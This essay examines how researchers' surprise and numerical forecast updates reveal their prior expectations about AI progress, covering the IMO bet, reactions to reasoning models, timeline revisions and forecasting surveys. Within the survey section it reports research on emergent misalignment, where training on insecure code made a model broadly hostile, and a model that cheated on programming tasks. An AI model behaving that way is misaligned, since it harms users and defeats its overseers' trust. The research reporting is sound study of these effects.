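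Some people had reasons to hide surprise. Khaleej Times mentions that the excitement over ChatGPT annoyed rivals at bigger technology companies, who pointed out that the technology behind it wasn't really new. Their remarks alone would be weak evidence that they weren't surprised, because companies are reluctant to admit that a smaller competitor has surprised them. But Schulman and Leike said much the same about their own product, although they had a commercial incentive to call it a breakthrough.

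## Numerical updates and the reactions to reasoning models

An explicit numerical update reveals more about what a researcher expected than the word "surprised" does. The hypothetical researcher whose probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose from 30% to 50% after GPT-4 has given readers two numbers to calculate with, which they wouldn't get from a colleague who wrote only that GPT-4 stunned him. By the time reasoning models appeared, several people working on alignment were publishing such numbers.

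### From two numbers to a likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule, rearranged, gives the likelihood ratio of the evidence that changed someone's mind:

likelihood ratio = posterior odds / prior odds

The researcher's odds rose from 3:7 to 1:1, so the ratio is 7/3, or about 2.3. In her view, GPT-4 was about 2.3 times as probable if human-level AI will arrive by 2040 as if it won't.

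The ratio doesn't show how probable she had thought GPT-4 itself. She would have made the same update if she had given it 70% on one hypothesis and 30% on the other, or 7% and 3%. But her numbers do set an upper limit. Let H be the hypothesis and E the event. H and E together can't be more probable than H alone, so:

P(H | E) × P(E) = P(H and E) ≤ P(H)

P(E) ≤ P(H) / P(H | E)

The event's prior probability was therefore at most the hypothesis's old probability divided by its new one. For the researcher this limit is 30/50, or 60%, so GPT-4 had at least 0.7 bits of surprisal for her. If she later claims to have been 90% sure that GPT-4 would turn out as it did, that claim is inconsistent with her update. When an event lowers a hypothesis's probability, the same limit applies to the hypothesis's negation, so a fall from 50% to 30% gives a limit of 50/70, or 71%.

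This limit is often too high to be useful. It is low only when a small probability grows several times over. For example, someone who moves from 2% to 20% can't have given the event more than a 10% chance. Both calculations also make three assumptions, at least one of which is usually false for real updates: that this event alone caused the whole change, that the researcher meant the same thing by "human-level AI" both times, and that her probabilities are consistent with one another.

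### The Olympiad wager

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a forecast that they disagreed on and that would soon be resolved. They found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal, under contest conditions, at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

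Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8), or one bit of credit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit. Christiano at first added that if an AI did win gold, a reader who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter thought 5% more weight was more reasonable, since neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the rule to a footnote.

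He also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind, which people rarely do. It would perhaps push his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) "from 25% to 40% or something like that". His odds would double from 1:3 to 2:3, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Since he had also given a probability for the medal, we can work out how likely he thought it on each hypothesis:

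P(gold | transformative AI by 2040) = 0.40 × 0.08 / 0.25 = 12.8%

P(gold | no transformative AI by 2040) = 0.60 × 0.08 / 0.75 = 6.4%

So he thought gold by 2025 was unlikely even if AI was going to transform the world within two decades. From the two timeline numbers alone, we could have inferred only that he gave the medal at most a 62.5% chance, nearly eight times his real figure. The likelihood ratio also depends on what he meant by "something like that". It is 1.6 if he meant 35% and 2.5 if he meant 45%.

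By the same numbers, if every AI had failed, he should have lowered his 25% to about 23.7%. The change is small because he had thought failure 92% likely.

Christiano also wrote that gold might move his probability of a hard takeoff, an abrupt jump to far more powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. This is a likelihood ratio of 2.3, so he expected the medal to be slightly stronger evidence against his view that progress is gradual than against his timeline. Yet he described the wager as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous where many people are competing, because few had invested in proving theorems by machine.

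These two passages are hard to reconcile, because if the medal hardly tests whether progress is continuous, it shouldn't more than double the odds of a sudden jump. He also wrote that losing would be evidence that his error bars were too narrow in general, so the update may be about his own overconfidence at least as much as his framework.

### Five problems out of six

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025) recounts that in July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced experimental language models that had solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. One commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* at first doubted that the announcements met the bet's terms. A later comment reports that a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". The comment shows that Christiano accepted the outcome, but not whether he had raised his probability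 from 25% to 40%.

The discussion there doesn't seem to include a reaction from Yudkowsky to the result, but his probability estimate makes one less necessary. Although he won the bet, he had given the medal only a 16% chance, so it carried 2.6 bits of surprisal for him, compared with 3.6 for Christiano.

Christiano had been more confident in another forecast, which gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests. He explained that his real intuition was about how badly machines would do on such problems. By his rule the hardest problem was usually number 6, but it was number 3 if that was a combinatorics problem and number 6 was algebra. That exception applied in 2024, when Google's AlphaProof solved number 6 but failed on number 3. In 2025, the language models failed on number 6, which was combinatorics. So the intuition he trusted more seems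 to have been right, although he lost on the less direct measure of it.

He had foreseen how that could happen, writing in the comments that an AI with four attempts would probably get at least one easy set of problems, and that he had to raise his probability of gold because of this. According to Epoch AI, the 2025 contest had one hard problem instead of the usual two. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems as easy as the five easiest in 2025, according to difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, the US team's coach.

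The research institute Epoch AI concluded that it had learned little from the medals. In May, Google had announced that a version of Gemini had solved a problem from the US olympiad that Chen rated at 30. The five problems the models solved to win gold were rated lower, between 5 and 25. The new models were more reliable, since they made no logical slips with only one submission each, but Epoch saw no new ability in their proofs.

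Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI published its own forecasts. It gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold and some language model a 60% chance of solving three problems. It gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or show real creativity. Two language models then solved problem 3, which by that forecast was at least 4.3 bits of surprise. Epoch had said beforehand that such a success would mean at least a leap forward in writing proofs, but afterwards it called the progress incremental.

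This may be partly hindsight bias, but problem 3, normally a hard problem, was only of medium difficulty in 2025. Epoch had also warned in its forecast before the contest that medals are "a fickle metric". Epoch was wrong about problem 3, but the contest didn't contradict the belief behind its 5%, that language models couldn't yet solve the really hard problems.

Christiano's 8% and Epoch's calm reaction are also compatible, because they are more than three years apart. Suppose someone shared Christiano's 8% in early 2022 and had reached 70% by July 2025. Measured from the 2022 forecast, the medals carry 3.6 bits of surprise. About 3.1 of those bits came gradually as models improved, and only 0.5 came when the medals were won. A reader who looked only at reactions from July 2025 would see little surprise and miss most of the total. Any claim that a result was surprising therefore needs the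 date of the expectation it contradicts.

The same goes for Christiano's planned update. He gave the 25% probability in 2022, before ChatGPT and GPT-4, and had probably revised it before the contest. He also couldn't simply have doubled the odds he held by then, because once people expect gold whether or not transformative AI is near, the medal is only weak evidence for either hypothesis.

### Reactions to o1 and o3

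In December 2024, three months after o1-preview, OpenAI announced a stronger successor, o3. OpenAI had trained both models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. That winter, three alignment researchers with different views of AI development reviewed forecasts from late 2023.

Ajeya Cotra expected useful products to appear gradually on the way to very powerful AI, though she took seriously the possibility of an abrupt acceleration. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought AI would automate AI research first and that widely useful assistants would arrive only a year or two before superintelligence. Ryan Greenblatt's timelines had been a little shorter than Cotra's. He works at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

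| Entry | Cotra | Greenblatt | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Winter of 2024–25 | Winter of 2024–25 | Winter of 2024–25 |
| Delay | Weeks after o3, months after o1 | The same | The same |
| Object | Agents' speed of progress on programming tasks that take people hours; lack of everyday assistants | Benchmark scores; how far reinforcement learning scales | Scores on tests of agents; pace of new, larger base models |
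| Direction | Sooner for programming, later for assistants | Sooner | Sooner for agents, later for base models |
| Strength | "almost twice as fast as I expected" | "faster benchmark performance than I expected" | "faster than I expected"; median for AGI still 2027 |
| Earlier statements | Had funded tests in 2023–24 that she expected to last two to three years | Timelines a bit shorter than Cotra's in 2023 | A 2021 scenario that put useful assistants at the start of 2026 |

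Only Greenblatt named o1 and o3, citing them as evidence that reinforcement learning works at scale. The others were reacting to a year of progress that included both models. The three comments are not enough to separate the effect of o1 from that of o3, which would require statements from the autumn of 2024.

Agents had improved faster than Kokotajlo expected, and the large base models had come more slowly. These two surprises roughly cancelled out, so his median stayed the same. An unchanged median published on its own is therefore weak evidence that nothing unexpected happened.

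Cotra's figure of "almost twice" is unusually precise for a reaction, and she explained its basis. Models had taken about two and a half years to nearly master an earlier test, the MATH problems, after it was published. She had expected her new tests to last about as long and to be half solved by the end of 2024, but models seemed on course to master them by early 2025. She was recalling this expectation after the fact, but she had committed money to tests of a certain difficulty, a decision that is hard to misremember.

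A commenter disputed that agents had come so far. On one set of security puzzles, models other than o3 almost never solved those that took people more than 40 minutes. Someone replied that these times came from the fastest professional teams, and that ordinary specialists would need much longer. The same scores could therefore mean that an agent can solve puzzles that take people 40 minutes or several hours, depending on whose times are used.

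Cotra also said that if shopping and booking assistants had arrived as well, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's. She therefore treated their absence as evidence for slower progress. Kokotajlo's framework didn't imply that they would exist by 2024, so their absence gave him little reason to update. The same fact can be substantial evidence in one framework and almost none in another, so a critic who cites it against both has to show that both predicted the opposite.

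Ege Erdil, a forecaster who expected the economy to take decades to automate, reduced his median for automating all remote work from 40 years to 30. He mentioned companies' revenue and progress in reasoning. He didn't shorten it by a factor of two or three because progress on coherence over long tasks had stayed on trend. We can't convert the change in his median into a likelihood ratio without knowing what probability he gave to automation by some fixed date, both before and after the update.

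### Greenblatt's update down and his update up

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In August 2025, Greenblatt recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen good arguments that progress that year would be very fast and that the time horizon might reach eight hours by then. The horizon had in fact been doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

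Progress was therefore about 50% faster than the historical rate, but Greenblatt still became less confident that AI would automate AI research before 2028. He explained in the version of the post on Redwood Research's blog that he had thought even faster progress that year was quite plausible. Not seeing it affected his forecast more than the speedup did. A reader who knew only that progress had sped up would have guessed that he had become more confident.

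Half a year later, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026), he moved the other way, raising his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Those figures give a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, but he explained that the 30% was for a weaker milestone, the point at which a company would do better to fire its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. For full automation he gave perhaps 26%. A rise from 15% to 26% gives a ratio of 2.0 and implies that whatever changed his mind had a prior probability of at most 58%.

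He listed several causes. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and a rival from OpenAI had beaten his expectations. He didn't consider this alone a large update, because some models are bound to be big jumps. But then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations too, even though he had already taken the earlier models into account. He had also watched AI systems do months or years of software work when they could easily check the results themselves.

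On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he now thought that models had time horizons about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of about 4, and he pointed to an earlier post where his predictions show the mistake. This error is the most useful part for a reader because it shows which assumption failed. He had underestimated how much it helps a model to test its own work and try again. His view that AI has poor judgment on work that is hard to check changed little.

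Greenblatt warned that his probabilities were unstable. In the week before he published, he had moderately lengthened his timelines just by thinking more. Someone who had asked him a week earlier would have calculated a larger likelihood ratio from the same events. Differences of a few points between two such updates are therefore not worth interpreting.

He had also described beforehand, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, what rapid progress would have to look like. He made a vague company forecast precise enough to be proved wrong and described the intermediate results it would require, though he thought it unlikely to come true. Anyone can compare later events with that description without relying on his memory or mood.

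### When the requirements move too

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, publishes its median forecasts every few months. One forecast is for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* on 2 April that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They wrote that progress in programming by AI agents had been faster than they expected over the previous three to five months.

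The shift of about a year and a half does not by itself show how surprised Kokotajlo was, because he had also changed what he required of an automated coder. He had previously thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate. He now thought one-year tasks would be enough.

In a crude calculation where task length doubles at a constant rate, lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings. Kokotajlo had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Counting from the start of 2026, the two changes together bring the date forward by about 19 months. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine of these, depending on which change is made first. AI Futures' actual model lets progress accelerate, so the split there could be quite different, but the lower requirement probably explains a substantial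 share of the shift.

The faster doubling time also reflects more than surprise. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave three reasons for it. New models had continued the fast trend of the previous two years, which was a new development. METR had also changed its set of tasks, and the new set showed a faster trend. Finally, the group had analysed the existing measurements further, which can correct an estimate without any new development.

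However, we can't subtract the change in requirements and count only the rest as surprise. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 impressed him. He seems to have concluded from using or watching it that an AI with a shorter time horizon could do more than he had thought. The lower requirement is therefore a reaction to an event, even though it appears in the model as a change of definition.

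Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author, moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030, about as far as Kokotajlo moved his, and the post mentions no change in Lifland's requirement. Lifland had shortened his estimate of the doubling time by less, to 4.5 months, but his date was further away, and a given change in speed moves a later date more. Their similar shifts therefore don't show that they were equally surprised.

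According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, had moved from 2027 to 2028 before the group published its scenario in April 2025. In early 2026, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* quoted him as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario and that his forecast was now around 2030. His April revision to mid-2028 followed. An unbiased forecaster's estimates should move in both directions. But these figures concern several different milestones, so a single trend line would confuse changes in his views with differences in what he was forecasting.

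In August the group replaced part of its method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which time horizon an automated coder would need, so they now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Their timelines became slightly shorter, but we shouldn't read this as mild surprise, because new evidence and the new method could have shifted the timelines in opposite directions.

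### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published an investigation of Anthropic based on internal data and interviews. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

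Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this "very unexpected". They took METR's finding to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, before the event, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, which corresponds to more than 4.6 bits of surprisal.

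The 4% still needs careful interpretation, because it applies to the true speed-up, which METR could only estimate. If METR could easily have reached the same conclusion with a true figure of 1.3, then the chance of such a report was higher than 4%, and the group should have attributed some of the excess to error. Outsiders can't judge how large that error might be, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

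The group then kept its model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. In the futures that remained, the median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027. The date moved later when the group also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May. This procedure assumes that the model was sound and only its settings were wrong. The group also considered whether the model itself was flawed, but reached no firm conclusion.

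Not everyone was surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that neither the speed-up nor the lack of bottlenecks surprised him, because he had made his large updates earlier. He was surprised that so many others hadn't. He reported that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, although an Anthropic document from six weeks earlier had already estimated at least 1.5. ETV Bharat reported that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Like OpenAI's staff when ChatGPT launched, McCandlish had seen the evidence before the public did.

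Mowshowitz suggested in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people were belatedly correcting an earlier failure to update. If he is right, a likelihood ratio calculated from their numbers overstates the report's evidence, because it also includes months of earlier evidence. Suppose a forecaster said 20% in the spring, should have reached 35% by October, and said 50% after reading METR's report. Her two public numbers give a ratio of 4, but the report accounts for a factor of only 1.9, and the evidence she had neglected accounts for the other factor of 2.2. Lifland, whose median went from about 2030 to 2027, had published a forecast less than three months earlier, so he had less time to fall behind. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz also said he thought people had updated too much, even allowing for their late corrections.

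In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam objected to the evidence itself, arguing that tests of AI favour tidy tasks that a machine can grade, while real research is messier. He cited OpenAI's figures for internal work, which showed that the length of real tasks its systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. Someone who accepts this could look at the same year as Lifland and lengthen their timeline. The size of an update shows how strong the forecaster thought the evidence was, and Naam's point is that this judgement can be wrong.

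Christiano had by then changed his outlook too. Mowshowitz quoted him as saying there was a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". In 2022, Christiano had put the probability of transformative AI by 2040 at only 25%. If that probability had since risen to, say, 90%, his odds would have grown 27-fold, or nearly five doublings. By the terms he wrote down in advance, the Olympiad medal would account for one of those doublings.

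## Surveys that recorded expectations before the result was known

When researchers record what they expect before they learn a result, nobody has to infer it from their surprise. At least one survey recorded such expectations for a finding about alignment, and several contests and surveys recorded them for the abilities of AI models. These records can also help a reader judge how far to trust evidence from reactions.

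### A survey about emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, to write insecure code had made it broadly hostile. Fine-tuning is extra training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples. In each of their 6,000 examples, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. When someone asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it listed leading Nazis and gave detailed reasons for each. The team called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

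Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. When the team removed the flaws from the code, the hostility did not appear. When they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them, for a computer security class, for example, the hostility mostly disappeared, even though the flawed code was identical to the code in the examples where the user hadn't asked for it. Betley pointed out that the code was identical in a reply to referees on *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

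Before publishing, the team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The list included the real findings, but the respondents didn't know which ones they were. Evans, who directs the nonprofit Truthful AI, called this "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and said that people had not expected the result. He also knew of no theory that had predicted it.

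*Nature* later published the work as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Neither the supplement nor the published exchange with the referees gives the survey's sample size, rating scale or scores. The supplement states only that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had predicted this kind of behaviour, and that researchers have generally found it surprising. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) mentions a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict the result. This is probably the same survey, so the two reports should count as one piece of evidence unless someone shows that the surveys were separate.

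The design avoids hindsight bias because respondents did not know the outcome and so could not adjust their memories to fit it. The long list of results also makes it harder to guess the outcome from the question. Someone who is asked only "Would it surprise you if insecure code made a model praise Hitler?" will suspect that it did, but has less reason to suspect any one result when the list contains many.

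The missing scores matter because the false results also provide a baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that respondents gave the real finding an average surprise score of 8 out of 10. If the false results averaged 4, respondents thought the real finding was unusually unlikely. If the false results averaged 7.5, respondents may have found any specific outcome hard to believe.

Even a reader who had the scores would have to interpret them, because respondents were predicting how surprised they would feel, not estimating a probability. Teams are also more likely to run such a survey when their own result has astonished them, so surveys like this one can't show how often alignment findings surprise researchers in general.

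These surveys are still much better evidence than opinions formed after the result was known. One of *Nature*'s referees called the finding "very surprising" and another thought it unsurprising given earlier work, but both already knew the result. Evans has since suggested that a model finds a generally malicious assistant more plausible than one that is kind and honest about everything except Python. Soligo and colleagues found that models can learn the narrow bad behaviour by itself, but that the general version is more stable and more efficient. If the same people took the survey today, with these explanations available, many might find the result fairly natural and believe that they always had.

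### What the respondents failed to predict

How wrong the respondents were depends on how the list described the result. Betley's team measured hostility mainly with eight selected questions, and also wrote 48 others before testing the model on them. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on the selected questions and 6% on the 48, which suggests the selection exaggerated the effect. A respondent who expected a few per cent of answers to be misaligned would have been close. But the same person might have rated the result as very surprising if the list described the model as hostile to humanity and didn't include how often this happened.

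Later experiments give conflicting evidence about how robust the effect is. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found it with other kinds of incorrect training data, and in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Evans also reports that Anthropic found it in a realistic setting, where a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced the effect, but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the experimenters then found that response length explained most of the apparent correction.

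The effect therefore seems to be real, but its size depends on details that no framework could be expected to specify. The finding is evidence against a framework only if that framework implied that narrow training has only narrow effects. The published accounts of the survey don't link respondents' ratings to their frameworks, so we can't tell whether anyone's framework implied this.

It is still a more direct test of beliefs about alignment than most reactions to GPT-3 or ChatGPT, because it concerns how a model's behaviour generalizes from its training rather than what the model can do.

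### How well experts predict experiments

A failed prediction is weaker evidence against a framework if experts often fail to foresee experimental results. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast how much effort people would put into a dull typing task under 15 different incentives, such as higher pay or a donation to charity. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank were no more accurate than others, and non-experts were about as good at ranking the incentives by the effort they produced.

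If AI is similar, one eminent researcher's surprise is a poor guide to what the field expected, and even a small survey would be better. DellaVigna, Pope and Eva Vivalt (2019) proposed in *Predict Science to Improve Science* that researchers routinely collect forecasts before announcing results, partly because people who already know a finding tend to think it obvious, a problem Betley's team tried to avoid.

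*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, asked machine learning experts which of two research ideas, such as two methods for getting round a model's safeguards, had scored better in tests. On ideas about language processing, the experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. A language model that the team had trained for the task and given access to earlier papers was correct 64.4% of the time.

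The study's question is harder in one respect, because both ideas in each pair had seemed promising enough for someone to test. Whether training on insecure code makes a model hostile is more a question of what kind of change occurs than of how large it is, and experts may be better at predicting that. But the study suggests that failing to predict one machine learning result is quite ordinary. If experts would have missed emergent misalignment whether their framework was sound or faulty, the miss has a likelihood ratio near 1 and is almost no evidence of whether a framework is sound.

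More recently, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduced a method for predicting such failures before training, using the training data, the model and the situations in which it will be tested. Its forecasts were significantly better than chance, which shows that such results are at least partly predictable. Future surveys could therefore compare experts' forecasts with those of a working method as well as with each other. However, the method's designers already knew about emergent misalignment, so their success doesn't show that the respondents should have foreseen it.

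### Forecasts of what models would be able to do

There are many more recorded forecasts of capability. Ajeya Cotra reviewed the early ones for Planned Obsolescence in 2023, with help from the journalist Kelsey Piper, and concluded that language models really had surprised experts. The table adds later results. *Superforecasters* are people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting contests. MMLU tests academic knowledge, and MATH tests contest mathematics.

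| Survey | Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest, mid-2021 | Superforecasters | Best MMLU score by June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| Hypermind contest, mid-2021 | Superforecasters | Best MATH score by June 2022 | About 13% | 50% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Domain experts | Chance of Olympiad gold | 8.6% | Gold in July 2025 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Chance of Olympiad gold | 2.3% | Gold in July 2025 |
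| AI Impacts, mid-2022 | Machine-learning experts | A model writes a high-school history essay | Years away | Within months |
| AI Digest, for the end of 2025 | 421 volunteers | FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest, for the end of 2025 | 421 volunteers | SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest, for the end of 2025 | 421 volunteers | Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
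| AI Digest, for the end of 2025 | 421 volunteers | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The Hypermind forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH by June 2022. This was understandable, since the test's designers had written in 2021 that scores were rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the contest, had been even less optimistic about MATH than the forecasters. In mid-2022 he forecast the scores for July 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither was far from his median. He had a written record of his earlier error to learn from, unlike someone who had only felt surprised.

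In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The institute later reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across questions on the International Mathematical Olympiad and three language model tests, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The surprisal of an AI winning Olympiad gold was 3.5 bits for the experts and 5.4 bits for the superforecasters.

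Even a recorded forecast may differ from what the forecaster's own framework implied. Both groups in the tournament settled on a cost of about $100 million to $180 million for the most expensive training run of 2030, while Cotra expected a run to pass $1 billion by 2025. A commenter on her review pointed out that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion. To learn what the experts believed when they arrived, an analyst should use their first answers.

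AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine-learning experts in 2016 and again a few months before ChatGPT's release. The experts' 2016 forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall, but progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics and faster in language. In the second survey, they expected it to take years for models to write a high-school history essay or beat an expert at answering easily looked-up factual questions, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

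#### Errors in the other direction

Recorded forecasts also show where progress fell short of expectations, which people rarely comment on. In the same tournament, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram by 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The median expert forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million.

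Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. They also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified.

The survey also measured the effect of an event on expectations without anyone having to call it surprising. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. o3 therefore raised expectations a great deal, and slightly too much. (This compares people who answered earlier with people who answered later, so it doesn't show how far any one person moved.)

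### Whether the forecasters were alignment researchers

Most of the people surveyed were not alignment researchers. Hypermind's contestants were practised forecasters, and AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning experts in general. The tournament's experts came from several fields, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

The AI Digest respondents come closest to a sample of alignment researchers. They volunteered through a newsletter and posts on X, and Epoch AI describes their views as fairly common within the AI safety community. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Cotra took part and came third. But the survey did not select for people who work on alignment, and most respondents with AI experience had five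 years or less.

Alignment researchers may have underestimated AI less than the experts and superforecasters did in 2022. In the Olympiad wager, Christiano's 8% was close to the experts' figure, and Yudkowsky's 16% was seven times the superforecasters'. But this is weak evidence because it covers only two people and one question. The better forecasts in the AI Digest survey don't resolve this either, because by 2025 everybody had seen ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1.

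Even if every alignment researcher had taken part, the forecasts might not show whose framework was better. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly lower on the benchmark questions than people who expected them later, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39). The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

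According to Epoch AI, Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away, disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards it. They could therefore make the same forecast for next year's scores and both be right. A benchmark forecast tests a framework only if people with a rival framework would have forecast a different score. The same is true of surprise at a benchmark score, which is weaker evidence than a forecast.

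### Comparing forecasts with the same people's reactions

A direct test of whether reactions reveal expectations would compare people's recorded forecasts with their own reactions to the result. No study seems to have done this for AI, so the method of inferring expectations from surprise has not been validated directly. Cotra's review comes close by citing both forecasts and later reactions, but the forecasts are mostly from superforecasters and survey respondents, while the reactions are from people such as Bengio and Hofstadter. The agreement between the two is good evidence that language models exceeded most expectations, but it doesn't show that any one person's reaction matched the probability they had given beforehand.

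Epoch AI provides two small tests of whether a reaction reveals the earlier forecast, with opposite results. The Epoch writer who analyzed the AI Digest survey had said in May 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. When it reached only 40.7%, he wrote that he had been wrong and suggested two reasons, including that he had given too much weight to o3. Anyone who read only his reaction would have inferred his forecast correctly. Epoch also reacted calmly to the Olympiad medals, although language models had just done something to which it had given only a 5% chance. Anyone who read only that reaction would have misjudged Epoch's forecast.

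The AI Digest data would allow a larger test. Some respondents added a range that they were 80% sure would contain the true value. Across the seven questions with such ranges, an average of 77% of the ranges contained the true value, close to the intended 80%. For the companies' revenue, though, only 64 of 111 did. If the other 47 people left a 10% chance on each side of their range, as is usual, each gave a probability of at most 10% to a result that far out, which would fit the low hypothesis in the Bayesian example.

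An analyst could look up what those 47 people wrote when the revenue figures came out and count how many said they were surprised. That share would replace the invented rate of 50%. The same share among the people who had thought such revenue at least 50% likely would replace the 10%. Some respondents will have written nothing in public, so it would also help to ask all 111 whether they were surprised, before reminding them of their forecasts. The rates might differ for alignment researchers or for other events, but they would come from real people.

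Until someone does this, the surveys are most useful for setting the prior odds. Suppose a machine-learning researcher said in 2022 that the jump on MATH surprised her. Since superforecasters and Steinhardt had expected far less, a reader might start with odds of 4:1, rather than even odds, that she had thought such a score unlikely. With the invented rates, her statement raises the probability from 80% to 95%. If she had said nothing, it would have fallen only to 69%. The reader's conclusion would be much the same either way, because the surveys provide most of the evidence.

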